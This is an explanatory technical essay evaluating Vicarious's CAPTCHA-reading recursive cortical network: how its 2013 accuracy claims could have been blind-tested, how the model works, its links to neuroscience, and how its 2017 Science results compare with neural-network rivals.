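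N ≥ [(1.645 × 0.300 + 1.282 × 0.470) / 0.23]² ≈ 22.7,

or 23 puzzles. The formula relies on the bell curve again, and NIST describes a correction that raises the answer to about 27. An exact calculation with binomial probabilities gives 26. The tester would reject the 90% claim if the program misread six or more of the 26 puzzles. A true 90% program would fail this test 4% of the time, and a 67% program would fail it slightly more than 90% of the time.

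The number rises quickly as the two rates get closer, as the same uncorrected formula shows:

| True success rate to distinguish from 90% | Random puzzles needed |
|---|---|
| 57% | 12 |
| 67% | 23 |
| 80% | 102 |
| 85% | 362 |

These numbers are for one CAPTCHA style. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the parts of a large benchmark need separate treatment because their questions do not come from the same distribution. The same applies to CAPTCHA styles. Testing Google, Yahoo, PayPal and Captcha.com with 26 puzzles each would have taken 104 puzzles. The founders had already agreed to a Skype call, and 104 is a modest number for a program that answered Bohannan's first puzzle immediately.

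### A blind test that keeps the method secret

Vicarious could have submitted to a much more rigorous test than Bohannan's without publishing its method. NIST was already testing commercial face recognition software this way. *Still Face Image and Video Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2013) describes the plan for one round, in which developers submitted compiled software and NIST ran it on new sets of images. The final deadline for several categories of entry was October 4, 2013, 24 days before Vicarious's announcement.

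In a similar test for CAPTCHAs, Vicarious would first freeze its program and give a compiled copy to a tester, such as a university laboratory. The founders said the program ran on a laptop, so the tester would not have needed special hardware. The tester would collect the puzzles only after receiving the program, so that the company could not have adjusted it to them. The 10,000 reCAPTCHAs that George had linked to would not have been suitable, because the company had held them for at least eleven months. Several people would independently write down the answer to each new puzzle, and the tester would keep the agreed answers sealed.

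The tester would also fix the styles, the number of puzzles and the scoring rule in advance. The program would run without a network connection and with nobody from the company at the keyboard. A blank answer would count as a failure, and the tester would publish the score for each style even if it embarrassed the company.

NIST's later rules show how a tester can enforce most of these conditions. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) prohibits software from adapting to the test data or contacting any server. If NIST detects an attempt to reach a server, it stops all of the organization's tests and deletes the organization's reports. NIST normally accepts a new version from a developer only once every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their software to the test. The software must also return an output for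 every input, even if it cannot find a face.

The rules also protect developers. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), companies encrypt their submissions, and NIST treats them as proprietary and doesn't share them without written permission. In return, NIST publishes all results under the company's name. A company can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software, so it can't hide its participation after seeing its score.

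An expert with enough time can work out a good deal about how compiled software operates, so Vicarious would have had to trust the tester, or stay in the room and take the laptop home afterwards. Cryptography has since provided another option. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a way for a company to prove that a model achieves a stated score on public data while keeping the model's weights, its learned numerical settings, private. Anyone can check the proof without running the model. The method applies to standard neural networks, so it would not have suited RCN without further work. Testers would also still need fresh puzzles, since a company could train on the public data first and then truthfully prove that its model scored well on it.

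A blind test would have shown whether the program achieved the claimed results on the styles tested and whether it needed only a laptop. Including a few styles that the tester had not announced would have given some idea of how broadly the program worked.

A live demonstration could not have confirmed that the program needed only ten examples of each letter, because a tester cannot tell from a finished program how many examples it learned from. To check this, the tester would have to draw a new font, supply ten examples of each letter, and let the program learn from them on the tester's machine. NIST does not allow training in its face recognition tests, so this would have to be a separate exercise. Repeating the exercise with a second font would also have answered Chris Eliasmith's question about fonts.

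The test would not have settled the method claim. Vicarious could have submitted a second version without the brain-inspired parts, but the tester would have had to trust the company about what it had removed and whether it had worked equally hard on both versions.

The test would have been even weaker evidence of generality. George told Scientific American that an algorithm that "solves vision in general" would be "a general AI system," and that CAPTCHAs were a stepping stone to one. Even if he was right, the test would have measured only how well the program read letters, which is a small part of vision. The magazine classed the CAPTCHA reader as narrow AI, alongside IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

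### When a demonstration is hard to dismiss

Ben Goertzel defended demonstrations more generously in 2014. He distinguished demonstrations that work from the partly faked ones he often saw, and compared Vicarious's CAPTCHA reader with a DeepMind program that had learned to play simple video games and impressed Google's Larry Page. Both programs, like IBM's Watson, had met a challenge that their makers did not define. They had also done something that Goertzel thought only people could do before, and that anyone could appreciate by watching.

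Using an existing challenge is a good answer to the suspicion that a company designed the task to suit its system. The designers of CAPTCHAs wanted programs to fail, and the designers of video games weren't thinking about AI. But the company still decides which existing challenge to show. If it tries its system on ten and demonstrates only the one that went well, the audience will get too favorable an impression. The company can also choose the examples within a challenge, and Vicarious's results looked much less impressive when Bohannan chose the examples.

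Goertzel's argument works best for tasks that no program has performed before, because one genuine success proves that the task is possible, and the error rate can be measured later. Solving CAPTCHAs was not such a task in 2013. Stanford's Decaptcha had already done it, although Gizmodo wrote that none of the earlier programs had worked. Vicarious's program might have been new in how often it succeeded and how few examples it needed, but a short demonstration is a poor way to establish either. A video game is more informative, because a single game contains a long series of decisions and is scored automatically.

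Goertzel was also mainly advising entrepreneurs on how to attract money, and Vicarious's $40 million round supports that advice. He did not regard the demonstrations as proof of progress toward general intelligence. He thought researchers had concentrated on such problems because narrow methods could handle them fairly well. He expected those methods to be much less useful for other tasks, such as working as a bicycle messenger in New York or writing a newspaper article about a developing story. Large language models can now write such an article, so even an AGI researcher can misjudge which tasks are out of reach for current methods.

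Phoenix told Bohannan that the CAPTCHA result was "just a sanity check" and that the company planned to connect its vision system to robots. He said a suitable benchmark would then be "Preparing a meal in an arbitrary kitchen." If an outsider picked the kitchen, the company could not adapt the robot to it beforehand, and the robot would have to recognize and handle dozens of objects in the right order. One success would be much stronger evidence than one solved CAPTCHA, provided nobody was controlling the robot.

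## How the recursive cortical network reads distorted text

In October 2013 Luis von Ahn and Chris Eliasmith could not judge from a short video how brain-like Vicarious's software was. Vicarious had already described the design in a patent application on the recursive cortical network (RCN), filed that May. The resulting patent, George, Kansky and colleagues' *Method and apparatus for recognizing objects visually using a recursive cortical network* (2016), was public about twenty months before the *Science* paper came out. It explains the basic structure, though its worked examples are corners, animal legs and cars rather than letters.

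RCN is a generative model, meaning it describes how an image could be produced. It can draw an "A" in many slightly different shapes. To read a CAPTCHA, the program works backward from the image and looks for the letters and stroke positions that would best explain it. An ordinary neural network, once trained, computes in only one direction, from the pixels to an answer.

### How the model draws a letter

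RCN represents the outlines of a letter separately from its surface. The outlines form a hierarchy in which a letter consists of features such as corners and curves, and these consist of short line segments. Many letters share the same lower-level features. Each feature is either on or off.

Pools connect a feature to its parts. Each pool represents one part that may appear in any of several nearby positions, and it selects exactly one position when the part is present. This lets the model tolerate a stroke that has moved a little. A pool can also allow for differences in the part's size or rotation.

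Pools alone allow too many combinations of parts. The patent gives the example of a corner made of a vertical and a horizontal line, each of which can be in one of three positions. If the two pools are independent, there are nine combinations, but only three are proper corners. The others include T-shapes and lines that do not meet. A larger shape with ten parts, each with nine possible positions, has about 3.5 billion combinations, most of which would not look like the intended letter. In their 2020 paper, George and colleagues point out that convolutional networks and Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory also rely on pooling, and that uncoordinated pooling represents shapes poorly because the parts can move independently.

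RCN uses lateral connections, which are rules about which positions in neighboring pools can occur together. If the vertical line moves to the right, the horizontal line has to move with it. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of vision models that process an image in repeated passes, gives a general reason for using local rules. There may be too many possible contours to store as large templates, but a program can piece them together by applying the same local rule repeatedly. The rules also have to be specific to the larger feature. A corner and a T-junction use the same two lines, but the lines meet in different places, so RCN keeps separate copies of them for each feature.

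Surfaces are simpler. The model divides the image into patches, and neighboring patches have the same appearance unless a contour runs between them.

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, express all of this as a single probability made up of local rules, which they call factors:

p(x) = (1/Z) exp[Σₐ fₐ(xₐ)], where Z = Σₓ exp[Σₐ fₐ(xₐ)]

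Here x is one complete description of a scene: which features are on, which position each pool has selected, what each patch looks like and which edges appear in the image. Each factor, indexed by a, involves only a few of the variables, written xₐ, and fₐ(xₐ) is their score. A score of zero means the combination is acceptable, a negative score makes it less likely, and −∞ rules it out. Z is the total over all possible descriptions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

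| Factor | What it connects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | A part and its M possible positions | 0 if the part and all positions are off; −log M if the part and exactly one position are on; otherwise −∞ |
| Lateral | The positions selected in two pools | 0 if they are compatible; otherwise −∞ (in the strict version) |
| OR | A part and all the larger features that contain it | 0 if the part is on exactly when at least one of those features is on; otherwise −∞ |
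| Edge and appearance | Two neighboring patches and the possible contour between them | 0 if they match and there is no contour; −c, a fixed penalty, if they differ and there is one; otherwise −∞ |

In the corner example, each pool contributes −log 3, so every combination starts with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The lateral factors eliminate six of the nine combinations. The remaining three have a total weight of 1/3, and dividing by this total gives each proper corner a probability of 1/3. Real images don't always follow these strict rules, so the model also has softer versions. In the "noisy" form of the OR factor, an edge can occasionally be missing from a letter that is present, or appear by chance.

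### From edges to a string of letters

The program looks for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, which is the description x with the highest probability given the image. It can't try every description, so it uses belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. Each part of the model repeatedly updates a few numbers, called messages, using the messages of its immediate neighbors.

*Recursive Cortical Network*, a 2021 blog post explaining the code Vicarious released, describes the steps. The program first applies filters that respond to edges, usually in 16 orientations. In a forward pass, it then carries this evidence upward, taking the best-supported position from each pool and combining the results into a score for every letter at every location. To make this fast, it temporarily drops enough lateral connections to leave a graph without loops, on which belief propagation finds the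 exact optimum.

This shortcut biases the forward pass toward high scores, because dropping some of the strict rules can raise a letter's best score but cannot lower it. The forward pass therefore tends to propose letters that are not there, so its output is only a list of candidates.

The backward pass checks each strong candidate letter. The program restores the missing lateral connections and works downward to find where every stroke would have to be and how well those strokes fit the image. If the fit is good enough, the program has identified both the letter and the edges that belong to it. This is useful for CAPTCHAs, because a program that has to cut a string into letters before reading them has difficulty when the letters touch. George and colleagues state in the abstract of their *Science* paper that RCN separates characters "without CAPTCHA-specific heuristics."

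A candidate may fit its part of the image well and still be wrong. In an example from the 2020 paper, a string contains "un," and the right side of the "u" and the "n" together look like an "m." The program therefore has to choose the set of letters that best explains the whole string.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the image contains six strokes, three from the "u" and three from the "n." A set of letters gains 2 points for each stroke that at least one of its letters explains, and loses 1 point for each letter, because any given letter is more likely to be absent than present. The "m" would explain four of the strokes, but it would lose another point because it needs an arch where the image has only a faint join between the two letters.

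| Letters chosen | Strokes explained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| m | 4 | 6 |
| u | 3 | 5 |
| n | 3 | 5 |
| m and n | 4 | 5 |
| m and u | 6 | 9 |
| u and n | 6 | 10 |
| m, u and n | 6 | 8 |

The letter "m" is the best candidate when each letter is scored separately. Among sets of letters, "un" scores highest because it accounts for all the strokes. Adding "m" to that set would lower the score by 2, because "u" and "n" already explain the strokes that "m" would account for. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away," and in RCN it comes from the OR factor, which counts a stroke once no matter how many letters could have produced it.

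The program does not need to list every set of letters to get this result. Consider two letters that compete for one stroke. Let E be the evidence for the stroke, a positive number, and let h be the rival letter's score from everything else, positive if the rival is probably present. When the program is looking for the single best explanation, the OR equation in the 2025 paper simplifies to

evidence passed to the letter = min(E, max(0, −h)).

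If E = 2 and the rival is almost certainly absent (h = −5), the letter gets both points. It gets one point if h = −1 and none once h reaches zero. In the forward pass, the program treats all rivals as absent, so "m," "u" and "n" each get full credit for every stroke they share. As "u" and "n" gain support, the four strokes stop contributing to "m," and only its penalties remain.

This process is not guaranteed to find the best answer. RCN's graph has many loops, and belief propagation can count the same evidence twice when it returns by another route. To correct for this, the program described in the patent traces its winning features back down the network and adjusts the score wherever two of them rest on the same pixel. George and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to give even approximately correct answers on such graphs, and that the order of the messages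 strongly affects accuracy. Some images are also ambiguous. A tightly spaced "rn" and an "m" may explain the same strokes about equally well, and a small change in the messages can then switch the program from one to the other.

### Why a few clean letters can be enough

RCN learns a character by recording and linking edges in a training image, rather than by making many small adjustments to reduce its errors, as a neural network does. The released code records the orientation, row and column of one edge, ignores everything within three pixels of it, and moves on to the next. It then links the recorded edges in pairs, beginning with the closest. The result resembles a wire model of that one character with slightly flexible joints.

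The fuller system in the patent also builds up a stock of reusable parts. In each new image, it first matches the parts it has already stored, such as a leg or a head, removes them, and stores what is left as new features. During this stage every pool contains a single position, so that the model records exactly where each part belongs. The pools widen only afterward, because a fixed grid of wide pools may not line up with the object. In one of the patent's examples, each pool covers five positions, but the model can still recognize the whole object only if it moves no more than one step to the left and not at all to the right. When the pools are centered on the object's parts, the model can recognize it in all five positions.

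RCN needs less training data mostly because it has less to learn. It trains on single letters and has a built-in rule for combining them into strings. It also treats a letter's outline as independent of its surface. A program that learned whole images might have to see 26 letters in each of 20 surface patterns, or 520 combinations, while one that assumes this independence needs only the 26 letters and the 20 patterns. Neural networks can also generalize to combinations they haven't seen, but they have to learn from examples that a letter's color is irrelevant to its name, which RCN assumes from the start.

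RCN also does not need to learn distortion. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of AI research inspired by theories of child development, neural networks that break CAPTCHAs train on large sets of distorted examples, whereas RCN trains on clean letters from representative fonts. Its pools and lateral connections account for distortions but not for new fonts, which is why Eliasmith's question about fonts mattered. Pools can accommodate a stroke that has shifted or tilted, but they cannot turn a one-story "a" into a two-story one, so the training letters have to include both shapes if the puzzles do.

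George and colleagues acknowledge that the more an algorithm assumes, the easier learning becomes and the fewer problems it can solve. For example, people find QR codes hard to recognize or remember, presumably because they lack the smooth contours of natural objects, but a convolutional network can learn to classify them, or even patches of random noise. RCN's assumptions suit letters unusually well because letters consist of strokes, their color rarely matters, and they come in a small number of basic shapes. The blog post describes a harder case, a chair that looks different from the one in training. If the pools are too rigid, the model misses the chair, and if they are too loose, it detects chairs that aren't there.

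Counting training examples also leaves out the engineers' work. They have to decide how far a stroke may move, and any images that help them decide are a kind of training data. The instructions for the released code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Reference implementation of Recursive Cortical Network (RCN)* reproduces, specify a pool size for the largest test. That code reads handwritten digits rather than CAPTCHAs, and its approximate accuracy rises from 60% with 20 training images to 97.7% with 1,000, so a couple of examples per character are not enough when shapes vary as much as they do in handwriting. This doesn't make the claim of data efficiency false, but the efficiency comes from prior knowledge about shapes, which a designer could have built in without studying neuroscience.

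### What came from neuroscience and what has been tested against it

There is good evidence that brain research inspired RCN's parts. The 2020 paper matches each main part with a finding about the visual cortex. Some groups of cells there respond mainly to oriented edges and others to colors and surfaces, much as RCN separates the two. Long-range connections in the cortex tend to link cells that prefer similar orientations, which corresponds to RCN's lateral connections. Pathways also run from higher areas of the cortex to lower ones, like RCN's backward pass.

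These parallels are real, but some of them apply to other systems too. Alternating layers of feature detectors and pools, for example, go back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual cortex and also appear in convolutional networks. Yann LeCun told Scientific American in 2013 that there were already many impressive neurally inspired vision results. Spanier (2018), in *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency*, a magazine review of the *Science* paper, noted with some admiration that all the methods RCN built on dated from before 2006. RCN's combination of methods sets it apart, especially its lateral connections and backward pass.

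Vicarious's researchers have also made some attempt to test whether the brain works like RCN. In *Explaining Visual Cortex Phenomena using Recursive Cortical Network*, Lavin, Guntupalli and colleagues (2018) ran the model on four effects known from experiments on people or animals.

When three dark discs with wedges cut out of them are arranged correctly, people see the outline of a triangle running across the blank space between them, an effect called an illusory contour. A recursive cortical network (RCN) trained on regular shapes also filled in the missing lines. The forward pass detected enough evidence for a triangle, and the backward pass then turned on the contour features expected of one. In a related effect, neon-color spreading, a blank area seems to take on a faint color from nearby lines. RCN's surface patches filled with color only up to the edge of the illusory shape.

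The third effect concerns border ownership, the brain's assignment of an edge to the object on one side of it. *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex* illustrates this with two pictures in which an identical short stretch of edge belongs to a light square in one and a dark square in the other. Some neurons respond more strongly when the object is on their preferred side, but only after a delay. RCN has two copies of each contour feature, one for each side. In the simulation, both copies started out equally active, and then one explained the other away.

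People recognize a partly covered object more easily than one with the same parts erased. RCN likewise scored a square highest when it was intact, lower when it was partly covered, and lowest when the same parts were missing. The model counts an erased edge as evidence against the square, but it treats a covered edge as unknown because the covering object explains why the edge isn't visible.

RCN was built to interpret images, and it deserves credit for producing all four effects without a separate mechanism for each. But the effects are fairly weak tests of a theory of the brain, because all of them were well known and some had helped to shape the model. George and colleagues list border ownership among the findings they considered when designing RCN, and give it as the reason for the two copies of each feature. Tai Sing Lee and My Nguyen had found that cells in the first visual area of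 the cortex, V1, respond later to illusory contours than to real ones, and Lavin and colleagues explain the delay by the order in which RCN passes its messages. But the 2020 paper cites Lee and Nguyen's study as one of the guides to choosing a good message order, so the agreement in timing is at least partly built in.

Other models can also produce the effect. Dileep George and Jeff Hawkins reported preliminary success with an earlier circuit model in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009). They also summarized Lee and Nguyen's measurements, in which the response to an illusory contour appeared after 70 milliseconds in the second visual area, V2, after 100 in the upper layers of V1, and after 120 to 190 in V1's deep layers. RCN reproduces the general order, from higher areas to lower ones, but its message-passing steps have no fixed length in milliseconds, and the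 2025 paper describes the result as "a qualitative match."

A more demanding approach is to compare a model with recordings from individual neurons on images it was not designed around. In *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes*, Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur (2019) did this for border ownership, using a different model, neurons in V2 and natural scenes. Lavin and colleagues' simulation of border ownership shows only that the activity of two copies of a feature separates over time, as it does in the experiments.

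Some evidence also suggests that the brain may not need lateral connections for the job that RCN gives them. Doshi (2025) found that a feedforward network, with no lateral or backward connections, could link fragments into contours much as people do. The brain does have lateral connections and may still use them for this, but the finding removes the argument that human-like grouping of contours requires them. It also suggests that later stages of vision may do more of the grouping.

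The most ambitious comparison is a proposed wiring diagram that matches RCN's computations to brain circuits. George, Lavin and colleagues (2018) assigned the computations to particular layers of the cortex in *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model*, and the 2025 paper works this out in much more detail. In the diagram, each small column of cells represents whether one feature is on or off. Cells in layer 4 collect evidence for the feature, cells in layers 2 and 3 check that it lines up with its neighbors, and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, does the explaining away. The researchers built the diagram by fitting the model to known anatomy, so its agreement with that anatomy doesn't count as a successful prediction. They call it "a starting point, not the final result," and acknowledge that some computations could belong in other layers.

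Experiments could contradict some of the diagram's predictions. Attention to an object should reduce, in particular layers, the activity of background elements that were active in the first forward pass. Silencing the pathway through the thalamus should impair explaining away. The second prediction is somewhat flexible, because George and colleagues suggest that a connection from layer 6 to layer 4 may provide a faster, rougher version of the same computation.

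## What the 2017 paper in Science established

*Science* published the paper on RCN online on October 26, 2017. Live Science noted that critics had called for a peer-reviewed account. The paper included scores on four CAPTCHA styles, a comparison with a neural network and a test on photographs of words. The scores were lower than the 2013 coverage had suggested, but the paper also gave figures for the claimed data efficiency.

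### One model, four styles

Vicarious reported that one model read 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of the puzzles from BotDetect (the Captcha.com scheme), 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Vicarious had named the same four sources in 2013. People read 87.4% of the reCAPTCHAs. According to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, an article published the same day as the paper, they don't reach 100% because some puzzles have more than one plausible reading.

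These figures are for whole puzzles. Vicarious released the images, and *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed, 2018) describes the reCAPTCHA set as 5,500 puzzles labeled by people, with 500 for training and 5,000 for testing. With 5,000 test puzzles, the sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points either way. RCN misread 5.7% of individual characters. The scoring ignored capitalization, which makes the task somewhat easier.

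For reCAPTCHA, the model learned from five undistorted examples of each character in the typeface Georgia, half the number the founders had quoted to Popular Science in 2013. One typeface was enough for this style of CAPTCHA, which partly answers Chris Eliasmith's question about fonts.

The phrase "one model" is ambiguous, because Vicarious's post does not say whether the other three styles used the same Georgia letters and settings, or whether the company kept the design and changed the fonts. The role of the 500 training puzzles is also unclear, because RCN learned its letters from clean type. Vicarious presumably used the puzzles to adjust settings such as how far a stroke may move. If so, labeled CAPTCHAs also gave RCN some help, though much less directly than they would help a neural network.

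### How 90% became 66.6%

Vicarious explained the difference from 2013 in one sentence of its post, saying that accuracy rose to as much as 90% when it optimized a model for a specific style. It did not name the style or describe the optimization, which could have included matching the fonts or cleaning up familiar backgrounds.

The "up to 90%" in the Vicarious press release is consistent with this explanation. But readers naturally combined it with George's statement in the same release about solving CAPTCHAs "in a general way." Scientific American reported that, by the company's account, the software read images "nearly as well as humans" and cracked a CAPTCHA 90% of the time. Readers would have expected one program that failed on one puzzle in ten. The general model of 2017 failed on 33% to 43% of puzzles, depending on the style, and scored 21 percentage points below people on reCAPTCHA.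 By the company's account, it had one program that scored 90% and another that handled many styles.

The 2013 headline figure is also awkward for George, who later faulted other CAPTCHA readers for exploiting weaknesses in a single type of puzzle. The lower figures did reach the public in 2017, when The World's *CAPTCHAs are supposed to separate humans from robots online*, for example, gave 67% for reCAPTCHA and about 57% for Yahoo and PayPal.

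UPI (2013) reported that Vicarious claimed 95% accuracy per letter on reCAPTCHA, which fits the lower scores better. If errors are independent, a program with that accuracy would read 70% of seven-letter puzzles and 66% of eight-letter ones correctly.

The later results allow a better estimate than assuming that letter errors are independent. In 2017 RCN got 5.7% of characters and 33.4% of puzzles wrong, so a failed puzzle had about a sixth of its characters wrong, or roughly one letter. A neural network that Yousef and colleagues ran on the same images had almost the same pattern, with errors in 2.0% of characters and 12.3% of puzzles. If RCN's errors were similar in 2013, a 5% error rate per letter would mean failing about 29% of puzzles. For 95% accuracy per letter to fit the 90% pass rate that George gave for reCAPTCHA, half the letters in a typical failed puzzle would have to be wrong.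 More likely, the two figures came from different versions of the program, and Vicarious already had a general model that solved around 70% of puzzles when it announced "up to 90%." This evidence is indirect, however, and the software may have changed a good deal in four years.

### Rivals with higher scores

RCN's accuracy on reCAPTCHA was well below the best published result. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) described a Google network that read house numbers in Street View photographs. They then trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA, and it read 99.8% of 100,000 test puzzles under case-sensitive scoring. The preprint dates from December 2013. The reCAPTCHA result was public by the revision of April 14, 2014, less than six months after Vicarious's announcement,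 and may have appeared in an earlier version.

Google's researchers had advantages that outsiders could not match. They trained on millions of puzzles, and Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* that Google also had access to the real reCAPTCHA generator, which supplies the correct answer with every puzzle. Vicarious relied on human annotators, and any mistakes they made would lower the score of a program that read the puzzles correctly. The 33-point gap therefore probably overstates how much better Google's network would have done on Vicarious's test images.

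Yann LeCun evidently had this result in mind when he took questions on Reddit on May 15, 2014. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* quotes him calling Vicarious "mostly hype." He said there was no public information about its technology, and that its only demonstration was "way behind" what ordinary convolutional networks could do. He was right about accuracy, even if Vicarious is credited with the full 90%. His charge of hype was harder to assess while the method was unpublished. He again called for benchmark results, this time naming MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, alongside ImageNet. Vicarious eventually tested RCN on MNIST, but George acknowledged in Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* (2017) that scaling such systems up to the things deep learning was already good at would take much more work.

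RCN looks much better when compared with programs that had no access to a company's generator and did not use deep learning. Bursztein, whose 2011 study supplied the 1% threshold, published a generic CAPTCHA solver with colleagues in 2014. It read 22.67% of reCAPTCHAs and 5.33% of Yahoo's puzzles, according to figures that Le and colleagues reproduce. RCN scored three times as high on reCAPTCHAs and more than ten times as high on Yahoo's puzzles. The test images were different, and the websites may have changed their puzzles between the two studies, but differences this large probably reflect a real improvement.

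### Did the rival need 50,000 times more data?

Vicarious's researchers countered in the *Science* paper that results like Google's required enormous amounts of data. Simanaitis Says' *GOTCHA, CAPTCHA!* (2017) quotes the paper's statement that a convolutional network needed "a 50,000-fold larger training set" and coped less well with altered images. According to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, the network the researchers used for comparison trained on 2.3 million images and reached 89.9%.

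The ratio depends on whether one counts images or letters. Five examples each of 52 capital and small letters make 260 images, and 2.3 million is about 8,800 times as many. But each image in the larger set shows a whole string. With six letters in each, the set contains 13.8 million letters, about 53,000 times as many as RCN was trained on, so the paper's ratio may be based on letters.

The difference in scores is a more serious problem. The network reached 89.9% and the general version of RCN only 66.6%, so the comparison does not show how many images the network would have needed to reach 66.6%. RCN's style-specific version, which scored up to 90%, would have been a better match, but Vicarious did not state in its post how many labeled puzzles it used to optimize that version.

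Yousef and colleagues gave a partial answer in December 2018, using the images that Vicarious had released. They trained a convolutional network of their own design on 475 of the 500 training puzzles and used the other 25 to check its progress. It read 78.3% of the 5,000 test puzzles correctly. Adding randomly stretched, warped and color-inverted versions of the training images raised this to 87.1%, and a deeper network reached 87.7%, which is within sampling error of the 87.4% for people. Answers needed correct capitalization, and the images were at half the resolution RCN used.

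A neural network could therefore beat RCN's 66.6% with far fewer than 2.3 million images. The 475 puzzles contain about 3,000 letters, at six or seven letters each, or roughly a dozen times as many as RCN learned from.

However, the network needed real puzzles in the style of the test, and someone had to collect and label them. RCN would still have the advantage on a new style with no labeled puzzles.

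The experiment also suggests that developers can use training data to give a network much of the knowledge about shapes that is built into RCN. Training on color-inverted images made the network ignore a letter's color, and training on warped images gave it the kind of tolerance for distortion that RCN gets from its pools. These alterations reduced the network's failures by about 40%.

| Reader | reCAPTCHAs read | Training examples |
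|---|---|---|
| RCN, general version | 66.6% | 5 clean images per character |
| Yousef and colleagues, original images only | 78.3% | 475 labeled puzzles |
| People | 87.4% | No special training |
| Yousef and colleagues, with altered images | 87.7% | 475 labeled puzzles and altered versions of them |
| Vicarious's comparison network | 89.9% | 2.3 million images |
| Google's network | 99.8% | Millions of puzzles |

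RCN is the least accurate entry in this table and the most data-efficient of the programs. Google's score comes from a different set of puzzles, but that does not affect either ranking. Some readers confused accuracy with data efficiency. Spanier incorrectly wrote that RCN broke CAPTCHAs with "higher precision" than deep learning methods. Axios correctly reported that deep learning was more accurate.

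### The letter-spacing test

The paper's second argument against the convolutional network was that it failed when the puzzles changed slightly. Vicarious generated a separate set of CAPTCHAs with progressively wider gaps between the letters. RCN still read them well, while the convolutional network's accuracy fell sharply. Wider gaps make a puzzle easier for people, so the failure suggests that the network had learned the usual layout of its training images along with the shapes of the letters. RCN learns letters one at a time and does not learn their layout. The test showed a real difference between the designs, but RCN was especially likely to pass it.

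Le and colleagues at Oxford had found the same weakness in their own networks seven months earlier. One network read 93.6% of artificial CAPTCHAs made to resemble Wikipedia's. Its score dropped to 65.2% when the researchers changed the spacing by one pixel, and to 24.0% when they added faint noise. Two networks that had scored over 90% on artificial Wikipedia and Facebook CAPTCHAs read almost none of the 500 real ones the team collected from each site. A network trained on one style nearly always failed on another, and training on reCAPTCHAs did not help even with Yahoo's similar-looking puzzles.

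This makes RCN's scores on four styles more impressive, especially if one trained model produced all four. It also means that Google's 99.8% does not measure how well its network could read distorted text in general.

But Le and colleagues also found that when they generated training puzzles with more varied distortions, the resulting network could handle the changes in spacing and noise. It read 81% of the real Wikipedia puzzles and 42% of the real Facebook ones. The brittleness therefore came at least partly from the training data rather than from a fixed limit of neural networks. A network trained on strings with varied spacing would have been a stronger baseline for comparison with RCN.

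### Words in photographs

The better evidence of data efficiency came from photographs of words, such as those on signs. George and his co-authors state in the abstract that RCN outperformed deep networks on a benchmark of this kind while being 300 times more data efficient. Because RCN was at least as accurate, unequal scores do not undermine this comparison.

In an earlier Vicarious preprint, *Generative Shape Models* (2016), Lou, Kansky and colleagues tested a related model without RCN's hierarchy on photographs from a 2013 text-reading competition, each cropped to a single word. The model read 86.2% of the words, compared with 84.3% for Google's PhotoOCR. On a second set, taken from Street View, it read 80.7%, compared with PhotoOCR's 78.0%.

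To train the model, the researchers rendered 52 letters in 492 fonts, which made 25,584 clean images. A program then compared the fonts and kept 776 images that could represent most of the others. The researchers also used 630 photographs to train the system to assemble letters into words. Lou and colleagues counted 1,406 training images in total, while PhotoOCR used 7.9 million, about 5,600 times as many.

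The *Science* paper's ratio of 300 is much lower. Dividing 7.9 million by the sum of all 25,584 font images and the 630 photographs gives 301, so George and his co-authors may have decided to count every image the program examined. That would be fairer, since choosing the most useful examples from a large set is a way of learning from the whole set. If this is the explanation, the company reduced its claim almost twentyfold between the preprint and the journal.

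The image counts are an incomplete comparison of the two systems' training data. PhotoOCR's 7.9 million images include both hand-labeled originals and altered copies, so the number of distinct photographs was smaller. Vicarious's system, RCN, also used letter combinations and word frequencies from Wikipedia, which the image count leaves out. Without such knowledge of English, RCN's performance dropped by about 15% and PhotoOCR's by more than 40%. RCN therefore depended less on guessing likely words, which supports Vicarious's argument that its system was better at recognizing shapes. But PhotoOCR dated from 2013, so a lead of two or three points over it does not show how RCN compared with the best networks of 2017.

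### What outsiders could check

Vicarious released its four sets of CAPTCHAs and three sets of MNIST digits: the originals, a version with parts of the digits covered, and a version with added noise. It also released code for a two-level version of RCN that classifies handwritten digits one at a time, an "unoptimized reference implementation" according to the instructions on Ecosyste.ms. It did not release the program that read strings of touching letters, so nobody could check the 66.6% by running the released code on the public CAPTCHAs.

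When Le and colleagues collected their test sets in March 2017, they found that Wikipedia and Facebook were using text CAPTCHAs, so there was still some security reason to withhold the full reader. But Phoenix himself was by then playing down the danger.

There are few outside replications. *Recursive Cortical Network*, a 2021 blog post, explains how the released code works but does not reproduce the CAPTCHA scores. Another programmer, who made a modified copy called *science_rcn*, reports that the digit program sometimes crashes when the training set is large, and works around this by substituting a fixed answer for each crash. Yousef and colleagues did the most thorough outside work with Vicarious's material. Their study shows that the test images are usable and that another method can score higher on them, but it does not confirm RCN's score of 66.6%, which they took from the *Science*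 paper without rerunning the model.

This lack of replication is not a good reason to think the result is wrong. Rebuilding the CAPTCHA reader from the written description would have taken a lot of work, and by the end of 2018 there was a more accurate way to read distorted text.

### How far the three claims held up

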